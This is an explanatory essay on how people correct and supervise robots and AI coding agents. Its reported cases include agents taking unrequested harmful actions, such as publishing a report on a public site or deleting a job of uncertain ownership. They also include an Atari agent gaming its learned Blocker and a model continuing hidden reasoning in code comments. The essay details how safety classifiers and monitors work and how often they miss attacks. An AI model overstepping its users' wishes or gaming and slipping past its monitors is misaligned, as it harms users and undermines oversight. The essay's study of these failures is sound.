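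In a toy kitchen, a real robot arm started on one skill and the person tried to switch it to another. With the multiplying method, the robot switched and completed the new skill 55% of the time. Without any steering, it happened to do what the person wanted 34% of the time. Pushing the arm by hand changed the robot's behaviour most reliably, in 89% of attempts, but the robot completed the right skill in only 30%. This was covariate shift again, as the push often left the arm in a position that the policy couldn't handle. Wang and colleagues had not yet run a separate user study, so it isn't clear how well newcomers would steer the robot.

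All these methods assume that the policy can produce a good action but often picks the wrong one, as *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out. If so, a program can also choose the action. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), a vision-language model marks out the intended path once, at the start of the task. A quick geometric check then chooses among five candidate batches of actions while the robot runs at 15 steps a second, which is more often than a person could choose. *RoboPrompt* (2026) reduces the person's work differently, by turning occasional human input into a rough draft of an action that the policy then refines. An adjustable setting determines how closely the policy keeps to what the person asked for.

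Selection works well with language agents because an agent can describe several approaches and the developer can pick one. But an agent shouldn't pick whichever command looks most like what the developer typed. Two robot motions a centimetre apart usually have similar effects, whereas "delete from customers_test" and "delete from customers" differ by one short word and could have very different consequences. The developer therefore needs to compare what the options would do.

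### Redirecting the plan in words

People can also leave the movements to the machine and change what it is trying to do. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, combined words with a joystick. Their system, LILAC, addresses the mismatch between a joystick with two axes and a gripper that can move and turn in six ways. A model learns which movement each axis should produce, depending on the situation and on the person's latest words:

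1. The person says, "Pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf." Pushing the joystick down now brings the gripper towards the book, and pushing it up and left later carries the book to the shelf.
2. The book reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, and neither axis can fix this.
3. The person says, "Tilt down a little bit." The joystick now controls the tilt, and the person straightens the book.
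4. The person presses a button to cancel the correction, and the joystick goes back to its previous function.

In LILAC, the person's words set the direction, and the joystick controls how far and how fast the robot moves. LILAC needed only 50 full demonstrations across five tasks, plus a small set of corrections. It needed so few partly because a language model, GPT-3, sorted phrases by whether they depended on the objects in the scene. "To the left" means the same thing in any scene, so one example can be enough.

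Twelve people tried LILAC, as well as a version without spoken corrections and a robot that carried out instructions by itself. They completed more tasks with LILAC and generally preferred it. But some ended up working mostly in correction mode, moving the arm along one axis at a time. LILAC also interpreted each phrase separately, so it couldn't understand "no, the other way".

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the joystick with spoken corrections. The robot has two policies. About every four seconds, the high-level policy uses the camera images to generate an instruction in words, such as "pick up the sponge". The low-level policy turns the instruction into movements of two arms. When the person says "stop" and then gives a correction, their words temporarily replace the high-level policy's instruction, and the low-level policy handles them in the same way.

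The system also records the camera images from the moment the person spoke and from the two seconds before, to allow for reaction time. Shi and colleagues then train the high-level policy to give the person's instruction in similar situations. This is essentially HG-DAgger with sentences as the actions, and it leaves the low-level policy unchanged.

They measured success at each stage of three tasks, with 20 trials per evaluation. The gains over the original policy, in percentage points, were:

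| Task | With a person correcting | Alone, after training on corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Packing three items into a bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Making trail mix | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

The people who gave the corrections had no background in robotics or computer science. After training, the robot began to correct itself, for instance by generating an instruction to open its gripper wider before trying again. But even when a person chose the instructions, the robot still failed fairly often. An instruction such as "move to the left" is useful only if the robot can carry it out accurately, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the robot's low-level skills were now the main limit.

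A person can also use words to correct a plan before the robot carries it out. In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, a program converts a sentence into a change to the planner's cost function, such as a penalty for going near an object. On tasks where the original planner had failed, one or two corrections led to success rates of 81% and 93%.

Coding agents already work this way. The developer describes a change, and the agent works out which files to edit and which commands to run. Many agents can also present a plan for approval first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Part of the difference must be because most of these requests are for safe, routine commands, and people may also read them less carefully. Still,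 a plan gives the developer a better chance to object to the right thing. "Merge all customers who share an email address" is easier to question than the twelfth of forty database commands that carry it out.

### When the machine asks for help

Even when a person can correct the machine with words and sketches, they have to watch it closely enough to know when it needs redirecting. In agent-gated methods, the machine calls the person instead. Such a method needs one rule for when the machine should ask for help and another for when it should take back control.

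An obvious rule is for the robot to ask for help when its doubt, measured by disagreement between networks as in HG-DAgger, exceeds a set threshold. Two methods that Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021 refine this rule. LazyDAgger reduces how often control switches, because the person has to work out what is going on each time they take over. Suppose the robot's doubt on successive steps is 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.53 and 0.47. With a single threshold of 0.5, control would change hands four times. LazyDAgger uses a lower threshold for returning control, so if that were 0.3, the person would take over once and stay in control until the robot's proposed actions were much closer to their own.

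With ThriftyDAgger, a robot asks for help when a situation is either new or risky. An empty corner of the table may be unfamiliar but harmless, while the last centimetre before a peg enters its hole is familiar but easy to get wrong. The robot measures novelty by how much its networks disagree, and estimates risk from its record of which situations led to success. The engineer chooses how often the robot should ask, such as on 5% of steps, and the robot adjusts its thresholds for novelty and risk to ask at about that rate.

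For a coding agent, risk is probably a more useful test than novelty. A command to delete records may be familiar, so a novelty test would not flag it.

A fixed budget can also make a robot keep asking for help after it has mastered the task, or ask too little while it is struggling. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, give another reason not to rely on a robot's uncertainty to decide when it should ask. In simulated driving, a car in front turned suddenly and the person wanted to step in, but the robot's networks agreed, so it wouldn't have asked for help. Later the networks disagreed on a curve that the robot could handle.

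Their method, AIM, learns to predict when the person would intervene:

1. The person supervises a few runs in the usual way and takes over when necessary.
2. For each situation in which the person took over, a network learns to give the person's action a score of −1. It learns to give the robot's action +1 if that differs clearly from the person's.
3. The network also learns to raise the score of earlier steps that lead to such situations, so the robot can ask before it gets into trouble.
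4. From then on, the robot asks for help when the score of its next action exceeds a threshold.
5. While the person drives, the robot keeps working out what it would have done. It takes back control once its action is close enough to theirs.

As the robot learns to act like the person, fewer of its actions get high scores, so it asks for help less often without anyone changing a setting. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in how much the person had to take over and how efficiently the robot learned, but they tested AIM only in simulation. AIM learns where the robot differs from the person, which isn't always where the robot is wrong, so it doesn't prompt the robot to ask for help when the person would make the same mistake.

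The rule for returning control could work for coding agents. After a developer takes over, the agent could privately predict each command before the developer enters it, and offer to resume once its predictions match the actual commands. Now, the developer usually has to decide when to hand the work back.

### How sure is sure enough?

Robots that plan with a language model can ask more specific questions. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model list several possible next actions and give each a probability. If someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it, the robot has to decide whether the chance that the person means the metal bowl is high enough to justify asking.

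KnowNo sets the threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose an engineer has 99 practice tasks with known answers and will accept a 10% error rate. The engineer lists the probability the model gave to the right answer in each task and takes the tenth-lowest as the threshold. If this is 0.2, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2 in a new task. If the plastic bowl gets 0.85 and the metal bowl 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead. If they get 0.55 and 0.35, both remain and the robot asks the person to choose.

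The right action will be among the remaining options at least 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. With a poor model, the agent has to ask more often. But the guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the practice tasks, and it is an average over all tasks. If relatives with a shared email address make up 2% of cases, an agent could get every one wrong and still meet the 90% target. The method also can't help if the right action isn't on the list.

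Driverless taxis combine asking for help with letting a person guide the plan. Waymo says its cars can contact a remote worker when they meet something confusing, such as a blocked road. The worker can answer a question or suggest a path, but the car's software decides whether to use the advice and does all the driving. A delay of a second or two therefore matters much less than it would if the worker were steering.

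### Who stops a coding agent, and why

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 and shows how often people and the agent each stop the work. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October and January the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

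People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand, which leaves less need to interrupt, to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

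This is plausible, but other explanations are possible. People who were comfortable with automation from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions. If experienced users also allow longer turns, each turn offers more time for an interruption, so they might not interrupt more often per minute. The figures also don't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed while nobody was approving actions.

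At Anthropic, giving Claude Code more control didn't appear to make its work worse. From August to December 2025, its success rate on staff members' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models may account for much of this.

On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. These were the most common reasons on each side:

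| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
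| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude's most common reason for stopping was to use the selection method from robotics, with the person choosing between options. Only about one stop in nine was to request approval.

The other side of the table shows a risk of training an agent on interruptions. At least 14% of interruptions came from people who had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves, and another 5% came from people who had changed their minds. The agent may have done nothing wrong in these cases, but RLIF would penalise it for all of them.

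Asking can reduce the need for supervision but can't replace it, because questions and interruptions seem to address different kinds of ignorance. An agent can ask about a gap in its knowledge only if it has some sign that the gap exists. It may ask whether to merge or delete duplicate customers because the request doesn't say. But if it assumes that a shared email address means a duplicate, it won't ask, and the developer has to interrupt. That may be why people most often stepped in to supply context or corrections.

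We can learn little about the quality of an agent's questions by counting them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as its planning mode may affect the figures. Cursor's Composer asked more and more questions because doing so let it avoid risky edits. A better test would compare what happened after a question with what the agent would have done without asking. Guo and colleagues' study of a web agent that asked for help didn't make this comparison either.

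Anthropic also studied about a million tool calls by other companies' agents. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. About 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share held in a session with 250 calls, an agent that asked only about irreversible calls would ask twice. Asking only about risky calls could therefore be far less tiresome than approving everything, provided that something can reliably recognise them. In this study Claude classified the calls, and it could see only one call at a time with its surrounding context.

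### A separate gatekeeper

Claude Code now uses a rule of this kind. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate model checks every tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

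A separate checker, rather than the user or the working agent, decides when to block an action and ask the user. This has an advantage over asking the agent to report its own doubts, because an agent that is confidently wrong may still trigger the check. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

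The limit on blocked calls also resembles LazyDAgger's approach to switching, since one blocked call doesn't give the user full control. But a robot's supervisor can usually see where the arm is when the robot asks for help. A developer who returns after an hour of automatic work needs longer to work out what the agent has done, and must start approving commands just when the session has begun to go wrong.

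## How well do people keep watch?

A stop button is useful only if someone is watching the robot arm, and an approval prompt is useful only if the developer reads it. People find it hard to stay attentive when a machine is usually right. Most of the evidence comes from drivers supervising cars that drive themselves. Their position is similar to that of a developer whose coding agent rarely makes a serious mistake.

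### Why attention falls

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare events during a long watch, and it declines with time. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) expected this decline to affect people who supervise automated cars, because they have to watch for rare, unpredictable hazards for long periods. In their simulated drives, people detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly over time, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

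Complacency means checking a machine less because it has earned trust, and it can affect even people who aren't tired. A single failure may not end it. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had people supervise a simulated car that let them do other things until they were needed. When the automation failed, their trust fell at once but later recovered fully. They watched the car more closely only during the failure.

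People who supervise can also lose situation awareness, which the psychologist Endsley defines as perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next, according to *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*. Drivers have to do this all the time while steering, but those who only monitor can drift out of the loop, which *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* defines as temporarily disengaging from both controlling and monitoring. After a sudden failure, they may not have enough time to regain awareness, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its backup driver was watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness*.

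Making people watch the road doesn't always prevent crashes. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits didn't prevent this. Only drivers with high trust in the car crashed, so they probably expected it to deal with the object.

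### How long a takeover takes

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 cases in which a car asked its driver to take over. On average, drivers needed 2.72 seconds to start steering or braking deliberately, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take far longer than the average, so a car that allows only the average time will not give them enough. Some cars allow even less. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two real cars warned the driver only about half a second before drifting out of their lane.

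Other failures come with no warning. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) simulated these by adding a steering error on a bend while people supervised the automated driving. Drivers took longer to react when the car drifted off slowly than when it veered off sharply. Mole and colleagues predict from these reaction times that plausible silent failures would often end unsafely.

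A dangerous command from a coding agent is usually a silent failure too, because its approval prompt looks like all the others. But the agent waits for an answer, so the developer has plenty of time to read the prompt.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how often people use that time. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

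Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. About 17% blocked it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a decline in vigilance, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed the command, since about 83% missed it even early on. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

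Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, the separate model that checks tool calls. It blocked 937 of them (89%), and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

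The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer would be with a live database. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether catching one makes people more alert. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the 89% figure leaves out how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. Still, if real developers caught such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would miss 59% of them.

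The study suggests that many people approve commands without really reading them, which helps to explain why users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used it for different work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

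### Training a blocker from vetoes

Even a perfectly attentive supervisor can't watch every action of an agent that works all day. The usual answer is to train a stand-in that learns to make the supervisor's decisions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, did this with agents learning to play Atari video games:

1. A person watches a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. The person sees each action before it takes effect and replaces any that would be catastrophic. The agent receives a penalty for proposing it.
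2. A neural network, the Blocker, learns from these decisions which actions the person would block. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little.
3. The person leaves, and the Blocker supervises the agent from then on.

Saunders and colleagues chose what counted as a catastrophe. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. In Pong it even worked on an agent that had previously received rewards for causing the catastrophe.

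Penalties without blocking didn't work as well, because the agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. After one agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30%. It seemed to forget how bad such actions were once it had stopped trying them.

The Blocker failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of this easy level and scores more points than it would on the next. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent began moving to the top right corner of the screen and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. Its death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The corner looked different from the rest of the game, so the Blocker probably had little training data for it. This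 is another case of covariate shift, here affecting the model that stands in for the supervisor.

Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames of training data and found mistakes in the person's labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting these and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A stand-in that learned from ordinary clicks on approval prompts would have much worse labels, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

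### Why better agents are more expensive to supervise

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the human overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. With an agent that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The estimated time for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which some dangers appear only after a lot of exploration, is at least a year.

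An agent that makes fewer mistakes is therefore harder to supervise. Rare mistakes are harder for people to notice, and they provide fewer examples for training a stand-in for the supervisor.

One solution is to look for mistakes deliberately. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the auto mode classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks included a set that Anthropic had never seen.

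### Fewer people, more robots

Another way to save labour is to have a few people supervise many robots. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, rank the robots by how much they need help and assign free supervisors to those at the top of the list. After an initial period, their best method gives priority to robots that are stuck, then to those that are unsure what to do, and then to those at risk of getting stuck. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, it achieved up to 8.8 times as many successes per unit of human time as the alternatives.

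The simulated supervisors were programs, and Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors understand every situation perfectly and can switch between robots instantly. The driving studies suggest that people can't. In the simulations, a supervisor had to stay with a robot for at least five time steps. If a person first needed five more steps to work out what was happening, ten people could give only about as much brief help as five perfect supervisors.

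In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. People often choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which can make a robot seem uncertain when it doesn't need help.

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives much of the supervisor's work to a model. The model estimates how close the robot is to completing its task and takes over when progress has stalled for several steps, much as people do. It then searches a memory of past interventions for a similar failure and steers the robot towards a situation from which the earlier attempt made good progress. On five tasks with a real robot arm, the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the robot's average success rate after training rose from 81% to 88%. People still have to deal with unsafe situations and with failures unlike any in the memory.

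The stand-in model in *UniIntervene* stays fixed while the robot trains, even though the robot's mistakes change. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps training the stand-in alongside the robot. The stand-in learns when to leave the robot alone, when to guide it back towards a successful demonstration, and when to hand control to a program that carries out the task using ready-made movements. At regular intervals, it also withholds help to find out what the robot can now do by itself.

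With this method, people controlled only 0.77% of training steps, compared with 18.84% for the original *UniIntervene* on the same tasks. But an automatic assistance program controlled the robot for about 55% of the steps. Without this program, the robot never succeeded at either of the two tasks tested. The method thus greatly reduces human supervision, though it requires a program that can already do much of the task.

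### Automatic supervisors for coding agents

*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for coding agents at Meta. Every few steps, a model reads the agent's history for signs that the agent is ignoring instructions, repeating itself or misusing its tools. If it finds any, the system adds advice to the history, for example to stop rereading a file that hasn't changed. Such problems occurred in about 29% of the runs sampled.

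Another model judged that agents recovered in 90.9% of runs where Wink intervened once and 79.1% of runs where it intervened several times. Some of them would probably have recovered anyway, so two smaller figures give a better idea of how much work Wink saves. When Nanda and colleagues compared Wink with a version that only detected problems, the share of checks that found a problem fell from 18.6% to 15.1%. In a 15-day test with real users, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session.

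Users can't see Wink's advice. This spares them interruptions, but it also hides how often the agent needed correcting, which would help them decide how closely to watch it.

Auto mode blocks individual actions instead of giving general advice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works from written rules, unlike the Blocker, which learned to imitate one person's decisions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first check clears most actions, and the model reasons carefully only about the rest.

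On 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to it overwriting the change's history.

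Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The tester study doesn't contradict this, because it measured how people typically behave, not how well a careful reviewer can do.

These stand-ins depend on people in different ways:

| Stand-in | Main source of its decisions | What people still do |
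|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues' Blocker | A few hours of vetoes | Nothing, unless it fails |
| *UniIntervene* | Past runs and interventions | Handle unfamiliar and unsafe failures |
| *UniIntervene++* | Rewards during training, demonstrations and a program | Step in occasionally for safety |
| *Wink* | Types of failure found in runs that users disliked | Correct the agent as usual |
| Auto mode | Written rules and the user's messages | Decide what to do after some blocks |

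### What happens without fresh human judgements

A stand-in can become unreliable as the agent changes, so there has to be a way to detect this. In *UniIntervene++*, the result of the task can show it, because it is clear whether a plug is in its socket. The Blocker had no such check, and once the person had left, it received no new labels to teach it about the corner of the screen. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back from time to time to label the new situations the agent reaches.

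If auto mode succeeds, Anthropic could lose a source of labels. It collected the 52 test cases partly from sessions in which its employees had refused an action. When the classifier approves actions automatically, users have no prompt to refuse. They may notice some bad actions later, but they are more likely to notice when the classifier blocks something harmless. If Anthropic adjusted the classifier only in response to complaints about blocked actions, the classifier would gradually become too permissive.

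Anthropic has other ways to find mistakes, such as reviewing flagged sessions and paying outsiders to attack the system. But reviewers see only what the safety systems flag, and the outsiders try only attacks they think of. The Road Runner agent found its corner by trying things nobody had thought of.

### Mistakes that look routine

Some mistakes are much easier to recognise than others. Anyone can see that a robot arm is about to drop a mug. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes like this, which a person could prevent at the last moment without being good at the game. They contrast these with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Robots make subtle mistakes too, and Deng and colleagues found that a computer memory module that isn't fully in its slot looks much like one that is.

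A harmful command may look routine. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. A command to upload code may not show whether the destination is private or public, and uploading private code to a public destination leaks it. Anthropic says that such overeager actions look like reasonable problem-solving.

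However, hidden danger can't be the main reason the testers missed the planted commands, because Anthropic describes those commands as clearly dangerous. The testers had the information in front of them, as did the drivers who crashed while looking at a stationary car. People would presumably miss subtler commands more often.

Clearer approval prompts could help, though only for people who read them. Anthropic now gives its classifier facts that a command leaves out, such as whether the destination is public and whether the command would discard unsaved work. The same facts could help a developer decide whether to approve a command. "This will permanently delete 4,000 customer records, and there is no backup" is harder to approve out of habit than a command that runs a script.

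## Which parts of correction depend on having a body?

A coding agent will wait if a developer leaves an approval prompt unanswered over lunch, but a person watching a robot arm swing a mug towards a laptop may have less than a second to act. Roboticists designed their correction methods for machines that move, break things and can't return to an earlier moment. Some of these limits don't apply to language agents, and others apply in a different form.

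### Fast machines and slow supervisors

The controllers in a robot's joints usually need a new target position at least 50 times a second. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a vision-language-action model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds per computation and outputs actions in batches that last from half a second to two seconds. While the robot carries out a batch, the model can't react to anything new. If a person pushes the arm then, only the joint controllers respond, and they push back to keep the arm on its planned path.

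Each batch is also slightly out of date when it starts. The model in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) took 76–97 milliseconds to respond, long enough for the robot to carry out another four or five commands. Suppose the arm is already passing over an obstacle when a new batch would send it underneath. Switching abruptly would jerk the arm, and averaging the two paths could steer it into the obstacle. The paper's method fixes the commands that the robot will carry out while the model computes, and plans the rest of the batch to follow on from them. With this method, a robot could light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds.

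People are much slower. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers of automated cars took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and a further 3.89 seconds to regain control. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost 200 metres in that time. In the slowest case, regaining control alone took more than 21 seconds. Asking drivers to take over much earlier doesn't solve the problem. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers go better when drivers have some time to spare but worse when they have far too much, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

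Robots also learn less from late corrections. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three equal-sized sets of expert data. Its reward was 4,165 when the corrections came promptly, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long one. A program supplied the corrections because people found the humanoid too hard to control.

But a supervisor can wait to correct a robot that isn't about to break anything. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one person left a robot stuck against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds before stepping in, because it sometimes freed itself. How quickly a supervisor must step in therefore depends more on what happens while they are deciding than on whether the machine has a body.

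By that test, a coding agent waiting for approval has almost no time limit, although its proposal may go out of date if the database changes.

The time limit returns when many agents run at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each propose a tool call every 20 seconds. Together they make 50 proposals a second, which is as often as a robot's joints need commands. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each proposal, the company needs 500 reviewers working at any moment.

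The company could instead check the agents' actions while they keep working. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that does this and can stop an agent when it finds a possible problem. But OpenAI warns that an action may finish before the system flags it. Like the driver of an automated car, the monitor has to react to something already under way. OpenAI also says that checking single actions is no longer enough for agents that run for hours or weeks, presumably because many harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result.

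### Coming to a safe stop

Freezing isn't always safe for a machine with a body. A robot arm that freezes while carrying a mug of coffee over a laptop leaves the mug above the laptop, and a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash. Liang and colleagues describe automated cars that start to slow down as soon as they ask the driver to take over.

A stop also has to take effect quickly. In *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018), people pressed a button to stop a robot arm just before it crushed an egg. A standard learning algorithm finished updating its estimates before it responded, so the arm stopped late by about the length of the update. A second version responded first and updated afterwards, which removed nearly all of this delay.

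Large computer systems have delays of their own. In November 2026, OpenAI described *Control Room*, a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) how this works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
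2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the server checks whether the job still has permission to run.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the server refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it works again. This is a sensible default for research jobs, but it would be dangerous for a moving car that depended on the model to steer.

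How much harm an agent can do in 35 seconds depends on its tools. A model that only writes text can do very little, while an agent with access to a database could delete it. Stopping further output doesn't necessarily end a command the agent has already started, so a deletion script could still finish.

Even an immediate stop can leave work half finished. Suppose an agent merges two customer records by moving all the orders to one record and then deleting the other. If the developer stops it between these steps, the database still contains a duplicate, which now appears to belong to a customer who has never ordered anything. Many databases can group changes so that either all take effect or none do. Grouping changes this way is much harder when a task also involves sending emails and updating a website.

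OpenAI warns developers in its instructions that "a stopped request does not undo earlier actions." It tells them not to restart the work automatically, and to have someone compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. There is also no general way to resume a conversation that the monitoring system has stopped. So although stopping a coding agent is physically safe, someone may have to clean up afterwards.

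### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer or act. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when someone interrupts it. They had models solve mathematics and programming problems, cut off the reasoning at points from 10% to 90% of its full length, and inserted one of three messages:

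| Interruption | Typical failure | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and answer now | The model continues its reasoning inside the answer | Answers ten times as long |
| "Please answer faster" | The model gives up reasoning almost at once | Accuracy down by 30% |
| A change to the problem | The model doubts the change and keeps to the original | Accuracy down by 60% |

In programming tasks, a model that had to answer immediately sometimes continued its reasoning in the comments of its code. Someone who measured only the official reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped reasoning.

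The third failure matters most for corrections. In one example, the model received a message that a score could range from 1 to y, not from 0 to y. It reread the original problem, noticed the contradiction and went back and forth between the two versions. This kind of doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors that followed such changes. Accuracy dropped most when the change came late, after the model had done most of its reasoning from the old version. The robot with an outdated batch of actions has a similar problem, but the model may fail to use a correction it has already received.

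Wu and colleagues partly solved this by adding a few sentences after the correction, written as if the model were reasoning, to state that the message really came from the user. This removed the drop in accuracy on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder mathematics and programming. With this addition, revising the reasoning usually took less computation than starting again.

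The main tests used fairly small models from 2025 on single problems without tools, so current agents may do better. Some doubt is also useful, because the files and web pages an agent reads may contain false instructions, and it shouldn't accept every message that claims to come from the user.

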